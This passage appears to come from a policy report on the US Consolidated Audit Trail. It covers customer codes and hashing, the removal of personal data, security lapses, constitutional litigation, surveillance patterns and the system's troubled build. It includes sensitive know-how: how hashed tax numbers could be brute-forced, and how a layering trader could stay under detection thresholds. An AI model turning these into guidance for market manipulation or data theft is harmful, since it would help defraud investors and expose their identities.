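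Commissioner Walter had argued for something similar in 2012, when she wanted brokers to send regulators automatic copies of their order messages. Changing now would be more expensive because every broker has already built a system to produce reports in the present form. FINRA has asked the SEC to keep the existing definitions and use those systems.

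## Following a customer without holding the customer's identity

A linked order history covers only one order, so it would not connect a spoofer's orders at different brokers. The CAT therefore also gives each customer a code, the CAT Customer ID (CCID), and attaches it to all of the customer's orders. The code is meant to be the same at every broker, but it does not show who the customer is.

Suppose the trader in the earlier layering example had used three brokers:

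| Broker | Broker's code for the account | Activity in the stock within two minutes | CCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker J | J-3381 | Sells 1,000 shares at $20.05 | 90417 |
| Broker K | K-0072 | Posts and cancels orders to buy 8,000 shares | 90417 |
| Broker L | L-5516 | Posts and cancels orders to buy 7,000 shares | 90417 |

Each broker has only its own row. Broker J sees an ordinary sale, and the other two each see a customer who withdrew some orders. Without the last column, a regulator would see what looked like three different customers. The column lets a program look for customers who sell a stock while posting and cancelling large orders to buy it, whichever brokers they use.

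### From tax number to code

Blue sheets identify customers across brokers by tax number, which for most Americans is a nine-digit Social Security number. The original plan would have had brokers send these numbers to the CAT. The SROs and security experts from SIFMA's member firms worked out an alternative, which the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) describes:

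1. The broker runs the customer's tax number through a formula that turns it into a different value, the transformed identifier (TID). All brokers use the same formula, so a customer's tax number produces the same TID everywhere.
2. The broker sends the TID to an isolated database, the CCID Subsystem, separately from its other customer and account data. The tax number stays with the broker.
3. The subsystem transforms the TID again to create the CCID. If it already has a CCID for that TID, it uses the existing one.
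4. The subsystem passes the CCID to a second database, which links it to the customer's accounts. Regulators can then search orders and trades by CCID. The broker never learns the code.

The formula is a hash, a calculation that is easy to run forwards but impractical to run backwards. A hash protects a long, random password well but a nine-digit tax number much less, because there are only a billion possible numbers. Anyone who knows the formula can apply it to all of them and look up a stolen TID in the results. A computer that tries ten million numbers a second would finish in 100 seconds.

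The Financial Information Forum raised this problem in 2025 and asked that each TID be deleted once the subsystem had created the CCID. The SROs replied that the subsystem would then be unable to recognize a returning customer and would assign a new CCID with every report, even one from the same broker. They added that only a few pre-approved FINRA CAT staff can get temporary access to the TIDs, to fix operational problems. The SEC accepted this response in January 2026.

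The SROs' reply explains why the subsystem must store something, but the Forum thinks FINRA CAT could avoid keeping TIDs in their present form. For example, FINRA CAT could scramble each TID again with a secret key and store only the result. The subsystem would still recognize a returning customer, but a thief who took the database without the key could not test guesses against it.

### From the code to a name

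The account codes in the table are Firm Designated IDs (FDIDs). A broker gives each trading account a lasting FDID, and a customer account's FDID must differ from its account number. A customer's FDIDs at different brokers have nothing in common, so the regulator needs the CCID to link them.

To identify customer 90417, a regulator would:

1. search the CAT for that CCID and find the three FDIDs and the brokers that reported them;
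2. ask one or more of the brokers for the name, address or year of birth of the customer behind its FDID.

The request has to use the FDID because the brokers do not know the CCID. Blue sheets contain neither code, so the request usually has to be manual.

A regulator who has a suspect's tax number can also enter it in the CAT's search tool and get the CCID. This is useful when insider trading investigators have identified a suspect and want to know what else that person traded.

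### Customers who are harder to follow

The method works best for people with a US tax number. A foreign customer might show one broker a passport and another a national identity card, and would then get two CCIDs because the documents have different numbers. The SEC acknowledges that this may hide the full extent of a foreign customer's trading. In the example, the sale and the false orders could then appear to come from different customers.

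Nominee accounts can hide who is directing the trades, even within the United States. CCIDs are assigned to the account holder and anyone else the broker is authorized to take instructions from. If a relative or employee opens an account and secretly trades on someone else's orders, the CCID belongs to the relative or employee.

Companies have CCIDs too, but it can be hard to learn which company a CCID belongs to. The SROs told the SEC that regulators could look up a company by its legal entity identifier (LEI), a public code for organizations. But according to their figures, only 37,627 of about 4.24 million US entities in the customer database (less than 1%) had an LEI. For the rest, a regulator generally has to ask the broker.

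### The removal of personal data

The SEC reduced the customer details in the CAT in three stages.

| Date | SEC decision | Customer details brokers still had to report |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Approves the SROs' plan | Names, addresses, birth dates, tax numbers and account numbers |
| March 2020 | Exempts tax numbers, full birth dates and account numbers | Names, addresses and birth years |
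| February 2025 | Exempts names, addresses and birth years of people with US tax numbers | Names and addresses of other people and of companies; companies' tax numbers |
| January 2026 | Makes the exemptions permanent, extends them to all customers and lets the SROs delete stored details | Account codes, TIDs and a few details such as the type of customer |

From the start, the plan kept personal details in a separate database from orders and trades. By 2025 the SEC no longer thought this was enough. It justified the February exemption by saying that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could still get names fairly efficiently from brokers. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, had also called in January 2025 for the CAT to stop collecting retail investors' personal information.

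Companies' tax numbers were dropped from the CAT partly because brokers were likely to enter a person's Social Security number in that field by mistake. Both numbers have nine digits, and brokers reported companies' tax numbers in plain text, so the misplaced Social Security number would have reached the CAT in plain text too.

The timing was wasteful, because the SROs reported the customer database as fully working only in July 2024 and the SEC began to empty it seven months later. The 2025 budget included about $35.5 million for the database, and the SROs expected the January 2026 changes to save $12 million. Much of the remaining cost continues because regulators still need a database that connects CCIDs with FDIDs.

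### What regulators lost

Regulators can no longer look up a customer's name in the CAT, so they have to ask the broker. This takes longer, depends on the accuracy of the broker's answer, and reveals to the broker which customer interests the regulator. That could matter if the broker is itself under suspicion.

Addresses helped regulators link accounts as well as find people. If five account holders at five brokers share an address, they may be nominees for one person. Regulators now have to get the addresses from the brokers before they can compare them, so they must already suspect the accounts.

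The CAT also no longer contains large traders' identification numbers, whose removal the SEC approved in March 2026. The Financial Information Forum had proposed using the CAT to find unregistered large traders, which is now harder. The SEC can use CCIDs to identify customers who exceed the trading thresholds, but it would now have to look elsewhere to see which of them already have a number.

Regulators have therefore gone back to using blue sheets to identify many customers. In 2016 the SEC expected brokers to report the same information through both systems for at most two and a half years. But its April 2026 request for comment, *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails and Data*, says regulators will continue to rely on blue sheets and manual requests, possibly more than before.

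Blue sheet responses partly defeat the purpose of removing the data. The Financial Information Forum told the SEC that one response can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers in plain text, next to the customers' trades. The Forum knew of no requirement to encrypt these numbers in storage. Stealing one response would expose far fewer people than stealing the full customer database would have, but regulators collect thousands of responses and have to protect each one.

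Brokers want a system that lets regulators make narrower requests. In its June 2026 letter, SIFMA urged the SEC to drop blue sheets for shares and listed options and let regulators send FDIDs to brokers through a secure central system. In the example, regulators would receive details of one customer instead of everyone who traded the stock at three brokers. SIFMA has suggested running the system through the CAT. The Forum proposes that FINRA operate it, and that the regulator requesting the data store the responses and delete them when its investigation ends. In March 2026 the SROs said FINRA was considering how to develop such a system. Regulators would still need blue sheets for bonds and older trades.

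### Security

Critics of the CAT often point to the SEC's own security record. In September 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings, in 2016. It later accused a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders of making more than $4 million by trading on stolen earnings announcements before they were published.

*Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor* (Randall, 2026) describes a more recent case, which the SEC's inspector general investigated. An SEC employee, who has since retired, opened the enforcement division's case system from home without authorization and let her adult son look at an active investigation while she left the room. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. She had also opened a second, related case that she had no authority to view. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

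Neither incident involved the CAT. The second is closer to the risk that worries many critics, because the employee needed no hacking skills. The American Securities Association (ASA), which represents broker-dealers and financial advisers, cited the inspector general's findings when it called for an end to CCIDs and an emergency security audit. It noted that the CAT must be able to handle at least 3,000 users at once, and said each of them could reach every investor's trades. The 3,000 figure is a capacity requirement, so it does not show how many people have access.

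The plan for the CAT requires several safeguards:

- Users must log in individually, with more than one form of identification, and can reach only the data their role allows.
- The SROs must keep CAT data away from staff who have no regulatory reason to see it.
- FINRA CAT and the SROs must encrypt data and keep and monitor records of access.
- Users may work with the data only for regulatory purposes. An exchange may not use other firms' data to win business.

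These controls do more to prevent unauthorized access than to prevent misuse by people who already have access. A log can record that an examiner looked up a CCID, but someone still has to judge whether the examiner had a good reason. The SEC has asked how to stop a user from targeting a person out of "personal, competitive, or political animus", and whether to publish the number of users and their purposes. It also asked whether to impose more controls on data that regulators download. SIFMA wants the SEC to revive parts of a 2020 proposal on CAT data security, so that regulators who use the order and trade data must meet current standards.

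Removing names has made theft of CAT data less dangerous, but a long trading history can still identify a customer. Company directors, for example, must publicly report the dates, sizes and prices of trades in their own company's shares. Someone with stolen CAT data could match one of those trades to a CCID and then read the director's other trades. The New York Stock Exchange went too far when it told the SEC that CCIDs contain no personal information and "therefore pose no cybersecurity or privacy risk".

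SIFMA raised a similar concern about regulators. Once they connect a person with a CCID, they can follow that person's trading indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the reason they asked for the name. The SEC replied that the plan's rules on security, access and logging are reasonably designed to prevent this. In March 2026 it let the SROs delete CAT data after three years instead of five. That limits how far back a regulator can look, but CAT still links new trades to the same CCID.

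### Davidson v. Atkins

A think tank and individual investors are asking a federal court in Texas to shut the CAT down. They sued on April 16, 2024, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*; Paul Atkins is the SEC's chairman. Their lawyers at NCLA, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, make three constitutional claims:

- The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the CAT collects everyone's trades without a warrant or any suspicion.
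- The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, and investors get none before the government takes their data.
- The First Amendment protects freedom of expression and association, and people's decisions about how to invest or donate their shares can reveal their beliefs.

According to the Washington Examiner, the plaintiffs rely on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) for their third claim. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that a civil rights group did not have to give the state its membership list. An investor's trades reveal much less about their beliefs than a membership list does, though trades in a fund that follows religious or political principles might reveal nearly as much.

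The Fourth Amendment claim has to overcome *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no protected privacy interest in records kept by their banks. Brokers' records look similar. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court required a warrant for a week or more of a suspect's phone location records, even though a phone company held them, because such records reveal too much about a person's life. The plaintiffs' case is stronger if a court sees the CAT as a detailed record of private choices rather than as ordinary business records of a heavily regulated industry.

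In July 2025, Judge Alan Albright put the case on hold until January 15, 2026, while brokers continued to report, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* (2025). The SEC had argued that its review of the CAT could settle the plaintiffs' complaints without a ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Wins Pause in Case Challenging Market Surveillance Tool* (2025). In February 2026, the judge extended the pause to July 15. The SEC then asked for six more months, and NCLA urged the court to refuse.

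Removing names addresses only part of the plaintiffs' complaint. They also object to the collection of the trades, and regulators can still link a code to a name without a judge's approval. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would not resolve the objection to collection, and it would make the government's role as collector even clearer. Legis1 reports that exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same trade data directly to the SEC, which would own the system.

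### Suspicion before or after the search

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce has defended people's right "to participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". In *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, Lofchie quotes her approvingly and adds that so much data in one place is an obvious target for hackers. The ASA objects to the CCID itself, which it regards as a way to track ordinary investors rather than a solution to the privacy problem.

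In its January 2026 order, the SEC defends the code by arguing that the CAT would be much less useful without a way to attribute trading to one customer across several brokers. The New York Stock Exchange, despite its weak argument about privacy, also makes a reasonable case that exchanges need CCIDs to meet their legal duty to police their members.

Much of the disagreement is about whether regulators can suspect wrongdoing before they look at the data. They often can in insider trading cases like the takeover described earlier, but in the three-broker example nothing looks suspicious until someone joins the rows. A rule that required suspicion first would leave that scheme hidden.

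One compromise would be to give codes only to heavy traders, since a retail investor who buys a few shares a month is unlikely to be spoofing. But without a common code, a trader could stay below the limit at each of several brokers, as is possible under the large trader rule. Limiting searches might work better. The CAT would keep every customer's code, but a regulator would need to record a specific reason, such as an automated alert, before viewing one person's full history. The plaintiffs in Davidson would still object, because they oppose the collection itself.

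Abolishing the code could also expose more people's names. When the SROs asked in 2025 whether to stop generating CCIDs, industry representatives warned that regulators would send more blue sheet requests. To find the trader in the example, a regulator might then have to ask every active broker for the details of everyone who had traded the stock, and the blue sheets would still show only the sale.

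## What surveillance does with the data and how well it works

Linked orders and customer codes let a regulator search the whole market for suspicious trading, but someone still has to decide what to search for and check whether the trading has an innocent explanation. FINRA, which does much of this work, processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). An event is a single record, such as a new order, a changed quote or a trade.

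### From an event to a case

A surveillance pattern is a program that searches these records for one kind of misconduct, such as layering or wash trading. A case usually develops from it in five steps:

1. The program finds trading that fits the pattern and generates an alert.
2. An analyst compares the trading with the news, the rest of the market and the customer's usual behavior, and closes the alert if there is an ordinary explanation.
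3. If there is none, FINRA asks the broker for records and an explanation.
4. If a broker or one of its employees seems to be responsible, FINRA can bring a disciplinary case. It has no power over most of the brokers' customers, so it refers suspected misconduct by a hedge fund or a private investor to the SEC, another regulator or prosecutors.
5. The SEC can issue subpoenas and take testimony, then settle with the suspect or sue.

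FINRA's *Key Statistics* give the number of events and referrals for 2020 to 2024, and the annual report gives them for 2025.

| Year | Average events a day (billions) | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315.4 | 1,781 |
| 2021 | 336.6 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521.0 | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546.1 | 1,935 |
| 2024 | 716.0 | 1,369 |
| 2025 | 884.9 | 1,729 |

Over these years the number of daily events grew 2.8-fold, while referrals fell by 3%. Surveillance did not necessarily get worse, because many of the extra events are probably automated quotes, which can multiply without any increase in misconduct. Referrals also count only what FINRA found and passed on. The statistics do not include alerts, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate how many alerts come to nothing.

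Many alerts concern mistakes rather than fraud. In *Expanding Rapid Remediation*, Talib, FINRA's head of surveillance, describes a program in which FINRA tells firms about apparent problems and lets them fix them without a formal review. The program uses more than 40 patterns, divided into 68 scenarios, and resolved 602 alerts in 2025.

In one case, a firm reported about 30 million events to the CAT with an institutional customer's account marked as the firm's own. Several surveillance patterns select orders by account type, so the error affected all of them. For example, a search for brokers trading ahead of their customers would give wrong results if a customer's orders were labeled as the broker's.

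FINRA also sends firms fewer requests now. Sam Draddy, who runs its market abuse unit, said on a FINRA podcast (2026) that blue sheet requests fell from about 273,000 in 2022 to 80,000 in 2025. Investigations that once took six to eight months now take less than half that time. Draddy credits better analysis of FINRA's existing data. The figures may not yet reflect the full effect of removing customers' names from the CAT, which began only in February 2025.

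The CAT's customer codes sometimes make a request unnecessary. Asquith reports that some trading that looked suspicious in one account turned out to be harmless once FINRA could see it in context. For instance, an investor who sold a stock heavily just before bad news might have bought the same number of shares through another broker, and so gained nothing.

### Surveillance by contract

An exchange can hire another organization to police its members, but it remains legally responsible for the work. FINRA took over surveillance of the New York Stock Exchange's markets in 2010, and most other exchanges have similar contracts. In 2025 FINRA carried out cross-market surveillance for 26 SROs, which together operated 35 stock and options exchanges. Contract work brought in $285.6 million, or 17% of FINRA's operating revenue, though this includes what its subsidiary earned from running the CAT.

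All the exchanges have access to the CAT, so each could search the whole market itself. But they would then repeat one another's work, and brokers might have to answer several regulators' questions about the same trades. Sharing one contractor, FINRA, reduces this duplication, but if FINRA's programs miss a scheme, the failure affects all 26 SROs.

These contracts would lose much of their value if FINRA could not use the CAT. Asquith has asked the SEC to guarantee the SROs' access if it takes over the system. The SEC's takeover proposal is open for comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1.

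### A layering case on two exchanges

In an invented example, the best bid for a stock is $30.00 and the best offer is $30.04. A trader wants to buy 2,000 shares for less than $30.04.

| Time | Exchange | What the trader does | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:04:02 | Q | Posts an order to buy at $29.98 | 2,000 |
| 11:04:03 | P | Posts orders to sell at $30.05, $30.06 and $30.07 | 12,000 |
| 11:04:09 | Q | Buys at $29.98 | 2,000 |
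| 11:04:10 | P | Cancels all the sell orders | 12,000 |

Other traders see 12,000 shares for sale on Exchange P, expect the price to fall, and withdraw their bids at $30.00. Someone then sells to the trader on Exchange Q. The trader pays six cents a share less than the original best offer, which saves $120, and can repeat this hundreds of times.

Exchange P's records contain some cancelled orders and no trade, while Exchange Q's contain an ordinary purchase. If either exchange searched only its own records for false orders followed by a trade on the other side, it would find nothing.

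Suppose FINRA searches the combined records for any customer who:

- posts orders to sell at least five times as many shares as it buys, or the reverse;
- cancels at least 90% of those orders unfilled;
- cancels them within five seconds of the trade.

The trader meets all three conditions, because 12,000 is six times 2,000 and all the sell orders disappeared one second after the purchase.

Many honest traders would meet them too. A market maker offers to buy and sell at several prices at once. If someone sells it 2,000 shares, it may expect the price to fall soon, cancel its sell orders and repost them a few cents lower. Its records would look much like the manipulator's, except for the new orders.

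The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how rare layering is. Suppose that customers trade shortly after posting orders on the other side a million times a day, and that 100 of these cases are layering. If the rule catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, about 5,000 of its 5,090 alerts are false. FINRA could make the rule stricter by ignoring orders that the customer immediately replaces and by flagging only customers who repeat the sequence ten times in a day.

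| | First rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Layering caught | 90 | 60 |
| Layering missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alerts | about 5,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are layering | 1.8% | 37.5% |
| Analysts needed, at 20 alerts each a day | 255 | 8 |

The first rule correctly clears about 99.5% of honest trading, yet over 98% of its alerts are false. The stricter rule takes much less work to run but misses four times as much layering. A trader who guessed the threshold could avoid either rule by reducing the false orders from 12,000 shares to 9,000, which is only 4.5 times the purchase.

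Brokers also have to decide how narrowly to set alerts when they monitor their own customers. In April 2026 FINRA fined Great Point Capital, a Chicago broker, $250,000 after finding that it had set its layering and spoofing alerts so narrowly that they excluded some potentially manipulative trading (FINRA, 2026). The firm accepted the fine without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA has also criticized brokers that reviewed alerts late, assigned too few staff to them or kept no record of what the reviewers found.

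A manipulator can also split a scheme between two products. In what FINRA calls mini-manipulation, a trader layers orders in a stock to move the price of an option on it, then trades the option. Markets Media reported that FINRA received more alerts after it adapted its systems to look for this. The increase may reflect a better search rather than more manipulation. FINRA found cases in heavily traded stocks at quiet times of day, although some brokers had assumed that nobody could manipulate such stocks.

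### Patterns learned from examples

A fixed rule works poorly when markets become volatile or manipulators change their methods. FINRA replaced 11 rule-based patterns for detecting manipulation with eight deep-learning models, as staff members Susan Tibbs and C.K. Chow explain in its podcast *Deep Learning* (2022).

Staff train these models on examples instead of setting a threshold such as "five times as many shares." They label many examples of trading as suspicious or harmless, and a neural network adjusts its internal weights until its answers match the labels. Chow's team treated this as an image recognition problem. If an analyst can see manipulation in a chart of orders and trades, a program can learn to recognize it there too.

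The team had three main difficulties:

- The volume of data was enormous, at over 200 billion events a day even then.
- For some kinds of manipulation there were too few known examples, so staff had to find more or construct them.
- It was hard to tell whether a model worked. Staff can compare the code for a fixed rule with the rule itself, but a neural network has no written rule to compare.

Firms' early reports to the CAT varied too much to be used for training, so the team first trained the models on older data and then had to adjust them for the CAT. Analysts still review everything the models flag, and staff decide when to retrain them.

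Labeled examples mostly come from schemes that someone has already detected, so a model trained on them may be weak at finding new kinds of schemes. CFTC staff similarly missed Navinder Sarao's spoofing in 2010 because they were not looking for it. Tibbs and Chow gave no detection or false alert rates, so outsiders cannot tell from their account how much better the models are than the old rules.

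### Finding suspects by their trading history

Insider trading investigations traditionally began with one company's announcement, as in the earlier takeover example. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2019), the SEC increasingly started with traders instead after it formed a market abuse unit in 2010. The SEC's ARTEMIS software searches trading histories for suspicious patterns across many stocks. Someone who makes a modest purchase before each of six takeovers might escape notice in six separate investigations but would stand out in such a search.

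Luck also produces some striking records. Suppose one account in 1,000 happens to buy any given company's shares in the month before its takeover. If purchases are independent, one account in a million will buy shares in two given companies in the month before each takeover. Among 50 million accounts, about 50 would do this by chance. With three given companies, the expected number falls to 0.05. The real number would be higher because many investors follow the same news and tips.

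Such searches were harder when the SEC had to collect trading records case by case, as Fortune (2016) reported before the CAT existed.

The SEC used the CAT in a 2022 case against Lawrence Billimek, who worked for an asset manager, and Alan Williams. It alleged that Billimek told Williams about large trades his employer was about to make, so that Williams could trade first, and that the scheme brought in over $47 million. SEC staff used the CAT to find that Williams had repeatedly traded ahead of the employer and to work out how he had profited.

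That pattern is strong evidence that Williams knew what was coming, but showing who told him requires evidence of contact between the two men, such as phone records or messages.

In an earlier case, the SEC accused Sean Wygovsky, a trader at another asset manager, of trading ahead of his employer's clients more than 600 times between 2015 and 2021. He allegedly used relatives' accounts, according to FinanceFeeds' *SEC catches front-running schemer with sophisticated data analytics tools*. The SEC credited its data analysis tools but did not name the CAT. The CAT's customer codes would not have revealed the family connection.

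Akin Gump's *A Quant and MNPI Enforcement Action* discusses a front-running case in which the SEC combined trading statistics with logs of the internet addresses used to access computer systems. Some logs were a decade old. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2022), calls trading data a "springboard" to subpoenas and testimony.

FINRA's strongest evidence that the CAT itself contributes is a group of cases that Asquith mentions but does not name. The accounts were at different brokers, and only the customer code connected them in the audit trail. FINRA says it would not readily have detected some of this activity otherwise. It is hard to judge how much of the CAT's cost these cases justify without knowing how many there were.

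### Does surveillance change conduct?

The number of cases is a poor measure of how well surveillance works, because it falls both when surveillance deters misconduct and when surveillance misses it. Researchers have tried to address this problem in different ways.

In *Stock Price Manipulation* (2014), Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš studied manipulation of closing prices. A trader might push up the last price of the day because funds use it to value their holdings. From prosecuted cases in the United States and Canada, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that about 1% of closing prices were manipulated, and that authorities detected and prosecuted only a small fraction of these manipulations.

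The study had to jointly estimate how often people manipulate prices and how often regulators catch them. If there are ten prosecutions for every 100,000 closing prices, the true number of manipulated prices could be 1,000 with 1% caught, or 20 with half caught. A statistical model can separate these possibilities if some factors affect only manipulation or only detection. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of those factors. But even if the true rate of manipulation were a fifth of the study's estimate, there would still be far more manipulation than prosecutions.

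They also found that regulators' budgets had a strong effect on both manipulation and detection. This is some evidence of deterrence, although budgets often rise after scandals, when penalties and public attention also rise.

*Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Suspected Insider Trading* (2015), by Michael Aitken, Douglas Cumming and Feng Zhan, compared 22 stock exchanges from January 2003 to June 2011, scoring how detailed each exchange's rules were and how well it could detect breaches. More detailed rules and surveillance were associated with fewer suspected cases of insider trading but higher profits per case. One explanation is that surveillance deters people who would make small gains but not those who expect large ones.

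In an earlier study of 42 exchanges, *Exchange Trading Rules and Stock Market Liquidity* (2011), Cumming, Sofia Johan and Dan Li found that markets with more detailed rules tended to be more liquid, meaning that investors could trade more easily and cheaply. The study is mainly about rules, so it provides less evidence about monitoring.

Comparing exchanges over time is better than comparing them at one moment, because lasting differences between countries matter less, but it still does not fully establish cause. An exchange may improve its surveillance at the same time as its technology, or because its market is growing and can pay for better surveillance. A European Union reform in 2007 changed the rules for many exchanges at once, so their individual circumstances are less likely to explain what followed there. However, the financial crisis began at about the same time, which makes the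 reform's effects harder to separate from those of the crisis.

All three studies make it plausible that surveillance deters some misconduct. But they use data from before the CAT, so they cannot show how much a linked database adds to the separate systems that came before it.

In November 2023, dealers had to start reporting trades in foreign governments' dollar-denominated bonds. FINRA contacted firms whose reports were late or inaccurate, and alerts fell by 78% within a few months, according to Talib. There was no comparison group, and Talib notes that firms make more mistakes when a requirement is new, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. When the next requirement takes effect, FINRA could easily test whether contacting firms reduces alerts by contacting a random half of them first and comparing the two halves.

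### Reconstructing events and writing rules

Regulators also use the CAT to study the market as a whole. After GameStop's share price soared in January 2021, SEC staff used the CAT to find out who had been trading. Their report that October found that the number of accounts trading the stock in a day grew from under 10,000 at the start of January to nearly 900,000 on January 27, a count staff could not have made with MIDAS.

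The staff also tested the popular explanation that the price rose because investors who had bet against the stock were forced to buy it back. They found that investors with large bets against the stock accounted for only a small part of the buying, and that the price stayed high after their purchases would have stopped affecting it. The staff would have struggled to establish this from public trade reports.

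The SEC's use of CAT data to justify new rules is more controversial. In December 2022, the SEC proposed four major changes to stock trading and relied heavily on CAT data for its economic analysis. SIFMA's *Government in the Dark* objects that nobody outside the SEC could check that analysis. Suppose the SEC calculates that a new rule would save individual investors two cents a share. A critic might suspect that the result depends on a few unusual days, or on which orders the staff left out, but would need the data to find out.

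SIFMA requested anonymized data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2023. The SEC's information office said it would not start processing the request for at least three years. The SEC adopted one of the four proposals in March 2024 and said at the time that it was not releasing anonymized subsets of the data. SIFMA argues that this breaches the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts have read to require agencies to disclose the data behind a proposed rule in a form that allows meaningful comment. The SEC adopted a second proposal in September 2024 and withdrew the other two in June 2025.

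The main argument for keeping the data closed is that anonymizing them may not work, because a single recognized trade can identify a customer, as it can with stolen CAT data. Trading firms could also use the data to study their competitors' strategies. SIFMA accepts that the raw data should stay private and has offered to help design a secure way for outsiders to review what the SEC used.

Government statistical agencies already let approved researchers analyze confidential records inside a secure system, and staff check the results before releasing them. The SEC could do this for the data behind each major proposal, though it would have to pay for the system and vet the users. Publishing its code and more detailed totals would be cheaper. Critics could then find mistakes in the method, but they would still have to trust the SEC's choice of data.

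In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it needs the CAT for policymaking. Without it, the SEC would have to rely more on public data, which are less complete but available for anyone to check.

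## Building the Consolidated Audit Trail, 2012 to 2024

The SROs declared the CAT complete on July 15, 2024, 12 years after the SEC ordered them to build it. Under the plan the SEC approved in 2016, the last brokers should have started reporting in November 2019. The early delays happened mainly because the first contractor never finished the system and the specifications stayed in draft. From 2020 the SROs met most of the dates on a new, longer schedule, but the customer database arrived a year and a half late.

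### Choosing a builder

Rule 613 gave the SROs 270 days to write a plan. They wanted to see technology firms' bids before settling the design, so the SEC extended the deadline to September 2014. The SROs eventually narrowed the ten bidders to FINRA, the software company SunGard, and Thesys, an affiliate of the firm that had supplied MIDAS.

The SEC approved the plan on November 15, 2016, giving the 21 SROs two months to choose the contractor and a year to start sending their own data. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* (2019) reports that the SROs picked Thesys on January 17, 2017, but did not sign the contract until April 6. That left Thesys 223 of the original 365 days to build a database for more than 58 billion records a day.

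A-Team Insight (2019), a trade publication, called the choice of Thesys rather surprising. FINRA already ran OATS and had lost the contest.

### A refused request and a year's delay

In August and September 2017, the SROs told brokers that the timetable had not changed. On November 13, two days before their own reporting was due to start, they asked the SEC to delay it by a year and to delay brokers' reporting by 17 months. SEC Chairman Jay Clayton said he would not support an extension on those terms, and the SEC did not grant it.

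The SROs missed the deadline anyway. In May 2018 SEC staff demanded a full work plan, and the SROs supplied one that month with another set of dates.

| Schedule | SROs start reporting | First brokers start | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan, November 2016 | November 2017 | November 2018 | November 2019 |
| Refused request, November 2017 | November 2018 | April 2020 | April 2021 |
| Work plan, May 2018 | November 2018 | November 2019 | November 2022 |
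| SROs' timeline in early 2020 | Already started | April 2020 | July 2022 |
| What happened | November 2018 | June 2020 | July 2024 |

The SEC's refusal made almost no difference to the early dates. The SROs started on the date they had requested, and the first brokers started two months after the date in the refused request. The SEC had insisted on the original deadlines but set no penalty for missing them.

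### The end of the Thesys contract

The SROs began sending data on November 15, 2018, but the system could not yet link reports into order lifecycles, and regulators could not search it. The next day the SROs said Thesys would finish these functions by March 31, 2019. Eleven weeks later they announced they were replacing Thesys.

The SROs published new reporting dates for brokers before they had chosen a new contractor. Their joint company, CAT NMS, held a webcast on February 20, *Industry Update on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2019), with an agenda that included the departure from Thesys and revised reporting timelines. The SROs' committee chose FINRA on February 26, and the announcement by CAT NMS (2019) kept those timelines in effect.

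FINRA was both a bidder and a member of the committee, so it did not vote. CAT NMS Plan's *Selection of Plan Processor for the National Market System Plan* (2019), a letter to the SEC, explains that the SROs held talks with two of the earlier bidders. The SROs chose FINRA, citing its experience with brokers' technology, its detailed proposal, and a demonstration of its search tools. FINRA signed the contract on March 29 and set up a subsidiary, FINRA CAT, to do the work.

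### What held up the first system

The evidence for poor contractor performance is fairly direct. Thesys had nearly 20 months between signing the contract and the SROs' late start, and had not delivered linkage or searching, which were the main reasons for building the CAT. A-Team Insight described missed deadlines as the most likely reason for Thesys's removal. But the SROs were responsible for managing Thesys, and had spent almost five months of the first year choosing it and agreeing on a contract.

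The lack of final specifications delayed brokers in particular, because a broker cannot program its systems to report an order until it knows which fields to send and in what form. Final specifications for order data were due on November 15, 2017. According to Markets Media, Thesys published a draft the following February, and in April 2019 the SROs were still presenting changes to a second draft. The SROs and Thesys also missed the May and August 2018 dates for opening a test system and for brokers' testing. Even if Thesys had finished the database in 2018, most brokers could not have been ready to use it.

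Data security was also unfinished when the database was due to start receiving trading data. The SROs and Thesys did not hire a chief information security officer until March 2018, and the SROs' committee did not approve the security plan until May. Security would therefore have delayed even a working database, but this does not show that security work delayed the software.

The delay caused by requiring competitors to act together is harder to measure. SEC staff identified deficiencies in project management, resources and governance, and asked the SROs to streamline their decisions. These findings fit Commissioner Aguilar's worry in 2012 about a single joint plan. However, the SEC had required the joint plan, so it had some reason to stress how the SROs ran the project rather than the joint arrangement. The SROs later met several deadlines while still acting jointly, which suggests joint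 control hindered the project but was not enough by itself to stop it.

### Brokers begin to report

In April 2020 the SEC formally allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases. Larger firms, and small firms that already reported to OATS, would go first, beginning with shares and simple options. More complicated options orders and customer details would follow. This gave FINRA CAT and the brokers a chance to find problems in the simpler data before adding the rest.

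The SROs had planned to start with shares on April 20 and options on May 18. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the SEC let them move these dates to June 22 and July 20, a delay of about two months that neither the SROs nor FINRA CAT caused.

Brokers and SROs were also arguing about who would bear the loss if someone stole the data. The SROs wanted each broker to sign an agreement capping the SROs' liability to that broker at $500 a year. SIFMA challenged this before the SEC in April 2020, and the two sides settled in May, allowing brokers to report without accepting the cap. In 2021 the SEC rejected the SROs' attempt to write a similar cap into the plan. The settlement came before the postponed start of reporting, so the dispute probably caused little or no delay.

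### Linking payment to dates

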